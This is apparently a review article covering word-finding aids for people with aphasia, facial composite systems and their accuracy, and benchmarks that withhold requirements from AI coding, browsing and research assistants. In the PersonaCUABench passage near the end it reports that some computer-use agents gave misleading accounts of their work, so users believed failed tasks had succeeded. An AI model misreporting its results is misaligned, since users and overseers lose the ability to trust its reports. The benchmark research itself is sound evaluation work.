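Participants described how people they knew already helped them find words. One woman's husband asks "Do you mean chicken?" when she is stuck. A man who couldn't find "sugar" said "coffee", and his mother understood. Participants wanted simple tools that accept speech, use pictures and keep sentences short. Some also wanted to practise conversations in advance, and to say more than basic phrases. One woman asked for an "assistive tool, not a directive tool", because she wanted to keep expressing herself.

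The first of the four aids resembles the husband's question. The user says or types a word or phrase, and an image generator draws it. She answers yes if the picture shows what she means. If she answers no, the system offers three alternatives, each with a picture, and she picks the closest. This lets her reject a wrong guess without having to find another word.

This worked well when the picture exposed a misunderstanding. One woman said "Sunday" and got a picture of an ice cream sundae. She said she wouldn't otherwise have realised that such a mix-up could happen, and that the extra steps were tiring but necessary.

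The system worked less well when none of its three options was right. When a woman who wanted a veggie sandwich rejected a picture of an ordinary one, the system offered "Sandwich, Wrap, and Burger". A man said "sheet", though he knew it was the wrong word, and the system offered "seat, blanket, and pillow". After five minutes he still hadn't found the word he wanted. Rejecting a guess didn't show what was wrong with it. One participant suggested offering more choices within a category, such as several kinds of cake, which would have helped the woman but not the man.

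Another aid turned a few keywords into three possible sentences. A woman who wanted to ask about buying a theatre ticket entered "employee, date, theater", and one suggestion was a question about whether the employee was scheduled to work there that day. Participants still valued having several sentences to choose from and edit. The aid seems to suit people who can recall the important words but struggle with grammar.

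Mao and colleagues didn't measure how often the aids recovered the intended meaning, and eight people with very different impairments would be too few for a reliable rate. The participants' reactions do show that a rejection button leaves some problems unsolved. Several also said the first aid would be awkward to use in a group, where the conversation moves on while the user is still checking a word.

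Users may say yes to a wrong guess. In the interviews, one man said that when he kept failing to get his meaning across, he would stop trying or go along with the other person's wrong guess. An aid that treats every yes as confirmation would record the wrong guesses he accepted as correct.

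## Faces built from witnesses' memories

When police have no suspect, they may ask a witness to help build a picture of the offender's face, called a facial composite. They show it to officers or the public, hoping someone will recognize the person. The witness has usually seen the face only once, while the people who might name it know it well. Researchers can therefore test a composite by asking people who know the person it depicts to name it, without needing a similarity score.

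### Parts of faces and whole faces

In a feature system, the witness describes the face and then chooses its parts. According to *Race and statistics in facial recognition*, the Los Angeles police introduced Identikit in 1959 and British police introduced Photofit in 1970. Identikit used drawings of features on transparent sheets, and Photofit used photographs. Frowd (2021) notes in *Forensic Facial Composites* that these kits had too few features to make every face and that operators couldn't resize the pieces.

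Computer programs such as E-FIT and PRO-fit removed most of those limits. An operator enters the witness's description, the program shows a first face, and the witness swaps, moves and resizes features until she is satisfied. But she still has to describe the face from memory and then judge it feature by feature. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* (Pike, Brace and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that a skilled operator could make a good likeness of someone he knew. Feature systems could apparently produce the right face, so the difficulty lay in the witness's memory and in conveying it to the operator.

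In a holistic system, such as EvoFIT or EFIT-V, the witness picks whole faces that look similar, which relies more on recognition than recall. The software analyses a collection of faces to find the main ways in which they differ, called eigenfaces. It can then describe a face with a short list of numbers:

face = average face + w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …

Each face is built by adding together eigenfaces in different amounts. Changing one of these amounts can slightly alter the whole face, so the witness never has to work on a nose by itself. EFIT-V shows nine faces at a time and bases the next nine on the one the witness picks. The first nine vary widely, but by the tenth screen the faces look much alike.

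### An EvoFIT session

EvoFIT shows 18 faces at a time and combines several picks. A session with the current version goes roughly like this:

1. The operator asks the witness to think back to the scene, picture the face and describe it freely, without guessing.
2. In a fuller version of the interview, the witness also thinks about the person's character for a minute and judges the whole face on seven qualities, such as honesty and masculinity.
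3. The screen shows faces without hair, ears or neck, and she picks the best overall matches.
4. The software mixes the characteristics of her picks to make new faces, and she chooses again.
5. She adjusts the whole face with scales for qualities such as age, weight and health.
6. She adds hair and the other outer features, along with any scars or jewellery.

Hair comes last because people remember strangers and acquaintances differently. People notice mainly a stranger's hair and the outline of the face, but they recognize a familiar face mostly by the area around the eyes, nose and mouth. Witnesses left to themselves tend to get the hair right and the rest wrong, which is little help to the people who have to name the face.

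*'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case from 2007. A week after a girl was attacked in a park in Blackpool, she built a composite of her attacker with EvoFIT, adding a scar and an earring at the end. Two visitors to the park recognised the face that evening and named a suspect. Police then found the girl's stolen property at his home, and a court convicted him.

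### How often people can name the face

The standard laboratory test copies police practice. A participant looks at an unfamiliar face, often for a minute, and later builds a composite with an interviewer who has never seen the target. People who know the target then try to name the composite without a list of options. *A decade of evolving composite techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies of this kind, in which 432 people each built one composite and another 637 gave 6,464 responses to the composites.

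The table shows simple averages of the naming rates in those studies after an ordinary interview, with the number of experimental conditions in brackets.

| | Built at once | After 3 to 4 hours | After 1 to 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature systems | 26% (3) | 14% (4) | 3% (8) |
| Artist's sketch | – | 10% (1) | 12% (3) |
| EvoFIT, outer features blurred | 67% (1) | – | 23% (9) |
| EvoFIT, outer features hidden | – | – | 41% (5) |

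Feature systems do reasonably well if the witness builds the face immediately, but police rarely get to a witness that soon. In one experiment with a two-day delay, participants made 100 attempts to name E-FIT composites and got none right.

The last column is slightly unfair to feature systems, because all eight of their conditions had a two-day delay, while most of the EvoFIT conditions had a one-day delay. Only one of the 23 studies compared the two methods directly. With a two-day delay, people named 21.6% of its EvoFIT composites of snooker players and 4.1% of its feature composites.

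Frowd, Erickson and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for delay, type of interview and other differences between studies. It estimates naming rates of 56% for EvoFIT, 22% for sketches and 15% for feature systems. The EvoFIT estimate is higher than the rate in any EvoFIT condition with a delay of a day or more, because the model also allows for shorter delays, so it isn't the rate police should expect. The paper's statement that EvoFIT composites were over four times more identifiable refers to odds. The model's naming rate for EvoFIT is 3.8 times the rate for feature systems and 2.6 times the rate for sketches.

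The interview also affects how often people name the face correctly. In seven comparisons, asking the witness to judge the person's character more than doubled the odds of a correct name. With a feature system and a delay of a few hours, it raised naming from 9% to 41%. How people view the finished picture matters too. People correctly named the EvoFIT composites in one study 54% of the time, and the rate was 74% when people viewed such composites from the side, which makes the face look longer and thinner. So some composites contain enough information to identify the person, but viewers miss it.

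A composite can also suggest the wrong person. In one of the best EvoFIT conditions, people gave the right name 46% of the time and a wrong name about 22% of the time. Frowd, Erickson and colleagues argue that a wrong name is less harmful than no name, because police can rule that person out. Whether police do so depends on how carefully they check.

There is much less evidence for EFIT-V. The only published naming study the analysis mentions found a correct naming rate of 20% after a short delay, no better than for feature systems in similar conditions. In the experiment by Pike and colleagues, which had a two-day delay, three people who knew the targets rated EFIT-V composites at 5.0 out of 10 for likeness and E-FIT composites at 4.1. These ratings favour the holistic method, but they don't show that anyone would have named the targets from the composites.

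### How far to trust the comparison

Most of the 23 studies come from EvoFIT's developers. Experiments across the field are also small, typically with only eight to 12 composites per method, each by a different witness. If one method happens to get two very good witnesses, everyone who sees their composites will do well at identifying the faces, and the usual analysis counts the viewers' agreement as evidence for the method.

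In *Fixing the Stimulus-as-a-Fixed-Effect Fallacy in Forensically Valid Face-Composite Research*, Lewis (2023) simulated experiments comparing two equally good methods of making face composites. A common analysis produced a significant difference in 20% of them and a newer one in 43%, when the rate should have been 5%. Only five of the 33 studies he reviewed fully allowed for differences between composites as well as between the people naming them. He estimated that detecting a moderate difference would take about 32 composites per method.

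The model by Frowd, Erickson and colleagues treats every response as independent, so its margins of error are probably too narrow as well. It gives an odds ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 for the benefit of the character questions. When the researchers treated each study as one observation instead, the range widened to 1.4 to 4.0.

EvoFIT's advantage over feature systems is probably too large to be an accident of this kind. After a delay of a day or more, its worst condition (17.6%) beat the best feature condition (11.3%). The benefits of the smaller refinements to the procedure are less certain.

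All the laboratory rates may be too high for real crimes, because participants are usually calm and sober, know that they will have to build the face, and have time to study it. In Bayless, Harvey and colleagues (2018), *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?*, 32 people built EvoFIT composites the day after watching a video of the target. Raters found the composites less accurate if the participants had been drinking when they watched the video.

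### Results from police investigations

Police forces have evaluated EvoFIT by counting how many composites led to a suspect. Frowd, Skelton and colleagues report that 20% did so in a six-month trial in Lancashire, and that the arrest rate was 19% in a year-long trial in Derbyshire. In a later trial in Humberside, with the outer features hidden, 60% of composites led to an identification. Of those identifications, 29% ended in a conviction, so about 17% of all composites led to one.

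An arrest is weaker evidence that a composite is a good likeness than someone correctly naming it in a laboratory study. Researchers know whose face the participant saw, but police may arrest the wrong person, or arrest someone partly because of other evidence. Police also choose which witnesses build composites, and the trials didn't assign cases to different systems at random.

The two rates also measure different things, so their close match is probably a coincidence. Frowd and Hancock (2010) compare an arrest rate of 23.4% in three police audits with a naming rate of 24.5% in the laboratory and conclude that the system works similarly in both settings. The laboratory figure is the chance that one person who knows the target will name him, while an investigation may need only one name from everyone who sees the picture. If 20 acquaintances each have an independent 5% chance of naming a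 poor composite, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Even a good composite will fail if nobody who knows the offender sees it.

Frowd, Skelton and colleagues say that police have used EvoFIT in over 8,500 investigations, with 5,000 recognitions and 1,500 convictions. The recognition and conviction figures are estimates based on the field trials. They are almost exactly what 8,500 cases would produce at the rates in Humberside, which had the best results. At the Lancashire rate, there would have been about 1,700 recognitions.

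### Whether describing a face damages the memory of it

A witness normally describes the offender before building a composite, and giving that description might make the face harder to recognize later. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

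Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in more than 20 laboratories and found the effect again, though its size depended on timing. Describing the robber straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points. When people waited 20 minutes and described him just before the lineup, the drop was 16 points. Neither version closely resembles an investigation, in which a witness may give a description days after the crime and see a lineup weeks after that.

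It is also unclear how much verbal overshadowing matters for composites. *Catching more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* (Frowd, Hancock and colleagues, 2011) reports that EvoFIT led to an arrest in 25% of cases across four police audits, and in 39% for forces that used a shorter interview with less detailed recall. Verbal overshadowing could explain the higher rate, but so could other differences between the forces. In other procedures, having witnesses say more about the face has helped. The character questions come after a full description and improve the composite, and one newer technique has witnesses write a detailed description beforehand as practice.

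### Whether building a composite leads to misidentification

A witness who has built a composite may later have to pick the offender out of a lineup. If she remembers the composite instead of the offender, she could choose an innocent person who resembles it. Holistic systems might increase this risk because their composites look more like real faces.

Pike and colleagues showed 245 people a video of a staged theft. About two days later, everyone wrote a description of the thief. Then 84 of them built a composite with E-FIT, 80 built one with EFIT-V, and the other 81 built none. They all saw a lineup of nine people an average of 20 days later. The thief was in about half the lineups.

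| | E-FIT | EFIT-V | No composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the thief when present | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Chose someone else when thief was present | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| Chose someone when thief was absent | 39% | 35% | 43% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. People who had used the holistic system made slightly fewer mistakes, so there is no sign that it misled them. But there were only about 40 people in each cell, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. For lineups without the thief, the results are compatible with EFIT-V reducing false choices by as much as 29 percentage points or increasing them by as much as 14. Because everyone wrote a description, the experiment tests the effect of building a composite but not verbal overshadowing.

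Most other research agrees. *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?* (Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 23 studies with 2,276 participants and, according to Pike and colleagues, found no significant overall effect. Most of that evidence concerns feature systems and sketches. Some experiments found substantial harm, and others found that building a composite helped people recognize the target later.

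### Evolving faces with a neural network

EvoFIT and EFIT-V predate modern image generators. Around 2019, researchers began to replace their eigenfaces with a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In *CG-GAN* (Zaltron, Zurlo and Risi, 2020), the user starts with nine generated faces and selects those closest to the target. The system then returns a mixture of them along with random variations. The user can also change a single feature, such as the beard, and lock others.

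Locks were necessary because the network had learned which features go together, so removing a beard, for example, could make the face look more female. The network had learned from photographs of celebrities, and the researchers warn that it may be unable to draw a scar if none of the celebrities had one, whereas the girl in Blackpool could have hers added.

Thirteen people tried to recreate generated faces, and expert users made three more composites. Other people saw a composite and five similar faces, and picked the right face 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Choosing among five faces is much easier than coming up with a name. The users could also look at the target face while they worked, so the test did not depend on memory.

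Results from tests where the target is visible may not hold when people work from memory. When Frowd, Hancock and Carson (2004) tested an early EvoFIT with the target visible, people named its composites about as often as E-FIT's. In their more realistic tests, people could rarely name composites from either kind of system, but EvoFIT did significantly better. Its main advantage therefore appears only when people can't look at the face and, like real witnesses, must rely on memory.

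### IdentiFace

*IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a common type of image generator that works by removing noise. The model starts from a written description, a simple sketch and a very blurred picture of the suspect, such as one from a surveillance camera. The witness then marks an area, such as the eyes, and describes how it should change, and the model redraws only that area. After each round, face-recognition software shows the witness the most similar real face in a database. The witness can then stop, continue or undo the last change.

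In tests with a simulated user, the better version of IdentiFace led the software to the right person 84% of the time on one set of photographs and 85% on another, compared with 66% and 70% without the repeated edits. But the simulated user chose which changes to undo by comparing each new face with the true one, which a witness cannot do.

The sketches, which a program made, also came from the true photographs. On the first set, a version given the description and the blurred picture but no sketch found the right person 1% of the time. A version given the description and the sketch but no blurred picture did so 53% of the time, so most of the identifying information came from the sketch. A sketch drawn from a witness's memory would probably give the model much less information.

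Eight volunteers also used the system, again with the target photograph in front of them. They succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts, each limited to 20 minutes. An attempt succeeded as soon as either of two recognition programs ranked the target first among about 18,000 faces. Nobody had to recognize or name the resulting face. People can evidently use the controls to copy a visible face well enough for software to identify it, but a witness would have to work from memory.

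The four failures are worrying because the software kept returning the same wrong face for a given target. In a real case, it would have repeatedly pointed to the same innocent person. In the tests, the target was also always in the database. If the offender isn't in it, the software will still show the witness whoever looks most similar.

That step could also change what the witness remembers. The volunteers could check each suggested face against the photograph, but a witness with only a faint memory might start editing the picture to look more like the suggested stranger. She might then recognize him in a lineup because she had seen him on the screen. The reassuring results of Pike and colleagues don't cover this risk, since their participants saw only artificial faces while building a composite.

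### When the picture looks more certain than the memory

A diffusion model draws every part of a face in equal detail, whether or not the witness remembers it. She may be sure about the eyebrows and have no idea about the mouth, but both will look photographic because the model fills the gaps from its training. An artist can leave part of a sketch vague. Someone who sees a photorealistic composite can't tell which details came from the witness, and might dismiss the right man because his mouth is different.

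Witnesses may not be good judges of their own composites. In the experiment by Pike and colleagues, people rated their own composites at 7.0 out of 10 on average, while judges who knew the targets gave them 4.6. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.19, so a witness's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the face is right. People who had used EFIT-V, which produces more realistic pictures, were more satisfied than those who had used E-FIT, but the judges also preferred the EFIT-V composites, so realism alone may not explain the difference in satisfaction. CG-GAN users mostly rated their composites higher than other people did, even though the users could see the target.

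Pike and colleagues point out that realism could also have the opposite effect, if viewers expect more of a realistic face and judge its errors more strictly. None of these studies tested whether people trust a photorealistic composite more than a rough one with the same errors. Researchers could test this by showing the same composite at several levels of realism and asking people who it is and how sure they are.

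Police can already show some of the uncertainty in a face by releasing several versions of it. Frowd, Skelton and colleagues describe a murder suspect in Wales who was on the run and might have changed his appearance. They made versions of his composite with different facial hair and accessories, and officers used all of them in the search. When police arrested him a month later, he had a beard much like one in the pictures. The same approach could work for a mouth that the witness can't remember.

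## Benchmarks that withhold requirements from text and coding assistants

Researchers can write down everything a client wants from a program, hide part of it from the assistant, and test what the assistant delivers. By contrast, police can't compare a witness's memory with the offender's face until they have found him. Software researchers also don't need a similarity score, because they can test directly whether the program meets a requirement, such as refunding the right customers.

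Recent benchmarks for coding, browsing and research assistants mostly follow the same steps:

1. Researchers start with a complete task and a way to check the result.
2. They remove or blur some of the requirements.
3. The assistant gets the reduced request. It can ask about the gap, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on without noticing.
4. If it asks, a simulated user with the complete task usually answers.
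5. The researchers check the result against the complete task.

These benchmarks often test the assistant on the complete request too, because it may fail even when it has all the requirements. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks with all the requirements and 40% with some missing, asking questions can be expected to raise its success rate by at most 30 percentage points.

Guessing games such as twenty questions, or the earlier one with 40 cities, are the simplest version of this design because they withhold only the target's name. They test whether a model can choose informative questions, but they leave out much of what makes real requests hard. In a game, the model is told that something is missing and that it has to ask, the player who answers knows the target, and a wrong guess only loses points. A client who orders a program may not realise that her request has gaps, and she may not know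 how to fill them when asked.

### One requirement from request to test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, use a fictional client to illustrate how a requirement can go missing. The client's software has to decide which cancellations qualify for a refund. With the details filled in, the example could go like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Complete request | Refund customers who cancel, but only if the company has approved the cancellation |
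| Reduced request | Refund customers who cancel |
| Question | Does every cancellation qualify for a refund? |
| Answer | No, only approved ones |
| Hidden test | Enter one approved and one unapproved cancellation, and check that only the approved one leads to a refund |

A program that refunds everyone will look finished to anyone who tests it only with an approved cancellation. The reduced request is also clear, so the assistant has to suspect that a rule is missing even though nothing in the request indicates it.

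Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) worked with real issues, which are reports of problems or proposed changes in public software. One was about Astropy, a Python library for astronomers that wrapped a certain kind of array in a special type of column when someone added it to a table. Its author proposed warning users first and ending the wrapping in version 5.2. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the issue without the version number, the references and the expected behaviour. The rewritten issue contains a statement that the wrapping may no longer be necessary and a question about how much notice users would need.

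An assistant that reads only this can't tell whether to remove the wrapping, add a warning or leave the code alone. The actual fix removed the wrapping, so an assistant that only added a warning would probably fail the tests. Such an assistant could first ask whether the change should happen now or in a later version.

### Software for paying clients

SWE-Clar, released in October 2026, has 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra worked out the requirements from clients' first requests and their later conversations with freelancers, and two reviewers checked the tasks. The assistant under test can inspect the files and question a simulated client without limit. It then has to write the software with no further help.

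When the conversation ends, the researchers continue it in two separate runs. In one, the assistant writes the software, which has to pass every test to count as a success. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, with half credit for incomplete answers. The runs are separate so that the assistant writing the code can't pick up hints from the questions.

| Model | Software passes all tests | Score on requirement questions |
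|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The software figures have a margin of error of about nine or ten points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The pass mark is also strict: GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements, but missing even one is enough to fail a task.

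To find out how much the questions helped, the researchers also ran two of the cheaper models without a client and with the complete requirements.

| Software passes all tests | No client | Client answers questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for Flash. Most of the remaining gap was probably due to information the models never asked for. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The models could have kept asking, and they had been instructed to clear up whatever was missing.

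Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time and incompletely 2% to 15% of the time. Sometimes a model described a requirement correctly but failed to implement it. For example, Luna's description of one program correctly included reporting an error for malformed historical data, but its code turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared.

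### How often assistants ask

SWE-Clar instructs the assistant to ask questions, so it measures how well the assistant asks but not whether it would ask unprompted. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the assistant in *PersonaCUABench*. They tested nine computer-use agents (assistants that operate a web browser) on 74 tasks. In information tasks, the agent finds and compares things on live websites, and in action tasks, it orders, books or sends something on a copy of a real site.

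A language model playing a particular user, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge, rewrote each task in that user's words. The rewritten request could omit or add requirements. The agent could ask this simulated user up to five questions. The table shows how often each agent asked at least one question, and how much its score fell compared with its score on the original requests.

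| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 31% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 32% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 28% |
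| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 42% |

Seven of the nine models asked questions on fewer than 5% of the information tasks. But the models that asked more often didn't have smaller drops in performance. Grok 4.6 hardly ever asked and had the smallest drop, while GPT-6 Astra asked most often and had an average drop.

One reason is that the agents mostly asked about the wrong things. Of their 609 questions, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Many of the questions on action tasks were requests for confirmation, which can be useful before a purchase but don't reveal missing details.

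The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the rewritten requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with the original, complete request, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%, because five tasks that had succeeded now failed and only one that had failed now succeeded.

The simulated user was partly to blame, since 78% of its answers in the main experiment added details not in the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. Given the original request, the agent succeeded without asking.

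Better questions would not have prevented most of the losses either. In 60% of the 1,230 cases where an agent scored lower on a rewritten request than on the original, the agent had worked on what the user mentioned and still got something wrong. In just 17%, the agent lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned. The exact split is uncertain because, after correcting for chance, human annotators agreed only weakly to moderately with the automatic labels for what a user had mentioned.

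### Missing information and ambiguous information

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of missing and ambiguous information in requests. They made six reduced versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were missing or ambiguous. The goal is what the agent should deliver, the context includes the files and sources it needs, and the constraints are rules about what it may do. In one task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is a request for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce.

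The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Agents succeeded only if they both completed the task and followed the constraints.

| Version of the request | Completed | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
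| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. The estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that any question would have brought out everything missing from the request.

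Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three areas, but for goals, the estimated damage was greater when they were ambiguous than when they were missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce is likely to notice and ask, while one with an ambiguous goal can pick an interpretation without asking.

A request with missing constraints, by contrast, still looks complete. The agents finished these tasks as often as ever but never succeeded, and the estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of runs. The success rate was 0% partly because the scoring holds agents to rules that nobody told them. Some of those rules protected credentials or private profiles, and a careful person might have checked before opening these, but other rules may have been impossible to guess.

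A model that does best with complete requests can fall behind others when information is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests, but across the six reduced versions they came fourth and last, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek's V4 Flash led with 24.8%. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. On reduced requests, they asked in 27% of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 9% to 11% with the other three.

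### Vague requests for research

A research report that misreads an unclear request can fail less visibly than a program that fails its tests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. The researchers made queries less specific by removing limits on scope, such as a time or place, replacing technical terms with everyday words, or removing the user's stated preferences for the answer. A fourth version of each query combined all the changes that applied to it.

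The table gives results for that fourth version on ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions. The score measures how well the report answers the complete query.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice | Score, complete query | Score, vague query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
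| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

In tests of DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 on two other collections, the vague queries didn't significantly reduce the share of citations that supported the agents' claims. The reports were as well sourced as before but answered a different question, so a reader could check every reference without noticing the problem. One query asked about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

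Agents that stated an assumption usually lost more points than agents that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, which would explain the larger losses even if stating assumptions does no harm. Stating an assumption also lets the user correct it, a benefit the score doesn't measure. If the report begins by saying that it covers bleeding in the lungs, a surgeon who meant something else can stop reading and correct the request.

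### Websites built on guesses

*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for building websites, uses the term "blind execution" for when an agent writes code from a flawed request without checking what the user meant. Of its four simulated users, one gives hardly any detail, one buries the request in chatter, one describes the design through moods and metaphors, and one makes contradictory demands.

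At each step, the agent can ask the user a question, write code, inspect the website it has built, or submit it. The researchers report that leading agents still tended to build from guesses.

Inspecting the website can't replace asking the user, because the agent checks the page against a list it wrote itself before looking. It can discover that a button doesn't work, but not that the user wanted a different button. If it guessed that the background should be white, a white page passes the check even if the user wanted another color.

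### Which questions help

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied which missing details matter most in software issues and which ones users can supply. On 700 issues with details removed, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as an error message, seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to fix it. This order is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

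A question about something important is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the reduced issue didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for things a user can see or copy, such as an error log or a version number. For example, "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" isn't.

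One issue described unwanted spaces in PDF files. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or came from the typesetting program's automatic spacing, which a typical user wouldn't know. CLARITI, a small model trained to ask about important and answerable details, requested screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions.

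The researchers compared these models on 250 reduced issues. Each asked all its questions at once before the coding agent started work.

| | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Original issue | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the important result is that it did about as well with 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the performance the agent had lost because of the missing information. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may ask better questions.

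As the number of questions rose, the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that bad questions do harm by filling the agent's input with useless material. As evidence, they cite a version of CLARITI they trained without the reward for answerable questions, which solved only 24.4% of issues, hardly more than the agent solved without asking anything.

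However, 34% of that version's questions were answerable, compared with 37% for the final version, and such a small difference can hardly explain a 12-point drop in the success rate. An even earlier version had a success rate of only 24.2% even though 38% of its questions were answerable, but it asked just 1.5 questions on average. The content of the questions must therefore matter in ways that the share of answerable questions doesn't capture.

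SWE-Clar seems to show the opposite, since its assistants stopped asking questions too early and would probably have done better with more. The results may differ because SWE-Clar's simulated client knows the complete requirements, while the simulated user in the study of software issues knows only what was in the original report, so the assistant there soon runs out of useful questions.

### Asking first or trying first

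The case for asking first is stronger when mistakes are expensive or hard to undo. A computer-use agent that misreads a request might spend money or send an email to the wrong person. Writing a draft first can also help, because a user can often judge it quickly and it may remind her of something she forgot to mention.

A simple calculation shows when each is better. Suppose the user needs time j to judge an attempt and time q to answer a question, and one answer is enough to get the result right. The assistant has a probability p of guessing right without asking. If it asks first, the user spends q + j. If it tries first, she spends j, plus another q + j if the guess was wrong. Trying first therefore takes less of her time on average when

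p > j / (j + q)

In the study by M R and colleagues, users took about 46 seconds to answer an extra question. If a picture takes 10 seconds to judge, the assistant should make one before asking whenever its guess has more than an 18% chance of being right. For a research report that takes 20 minutes to read, that chance would have to be above 96%.

Harm from a wrong attempt works like extra judging time. If it takes the user time h to put a mistake right, the condition becomes

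p > (j + h) / (j + h + q)

If an email takes 10 seconds to check but an hour to fix when sent by mistake, the assistant needs to be 99% certain of its guess before sending it unchecked.

The calculation assumes that the user notices a wrong attempt, but users don't always do so. In PersonaCUABench, after the agent reported back, simulated users believed that 56% of the failed action tasks had succeeded. The figure fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. Some of the agents' reports were misleading, and in other cases the agent had stopped where the user had asked it to.

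Coding assistants may also do worse when they start writing code before they have finished asking questions. In SWE-Clar, when models could alternate between the two, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. SWE-Clar suggests that the models confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. They may also have asked fewer questions once they had started coding. The result covers only two of the weaker models.

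People seem to learn from unsuccessful attempts. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which researchers rewrote a query after an unsatisfactory report, and in 176 of them the final query included information missing from the original. The reports may have helped people realise what they had left out, but each attempt meant reading a report that didn't answer their question.

An assistant can often combine the two approaches by doing the reversible part of a task and asking before the rest. In one PersonaCUABench task, a user with little money wanted to hire a freelancer but asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent the offer. One agent filled in an offer of $1,800 and stopped before sending it. The user could then judge a specific price and had nothing to undo. The benchmark's automatic check still counted the task as a failure because the agent hadn't sent the offer.

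### Requirements that people leave out themselves

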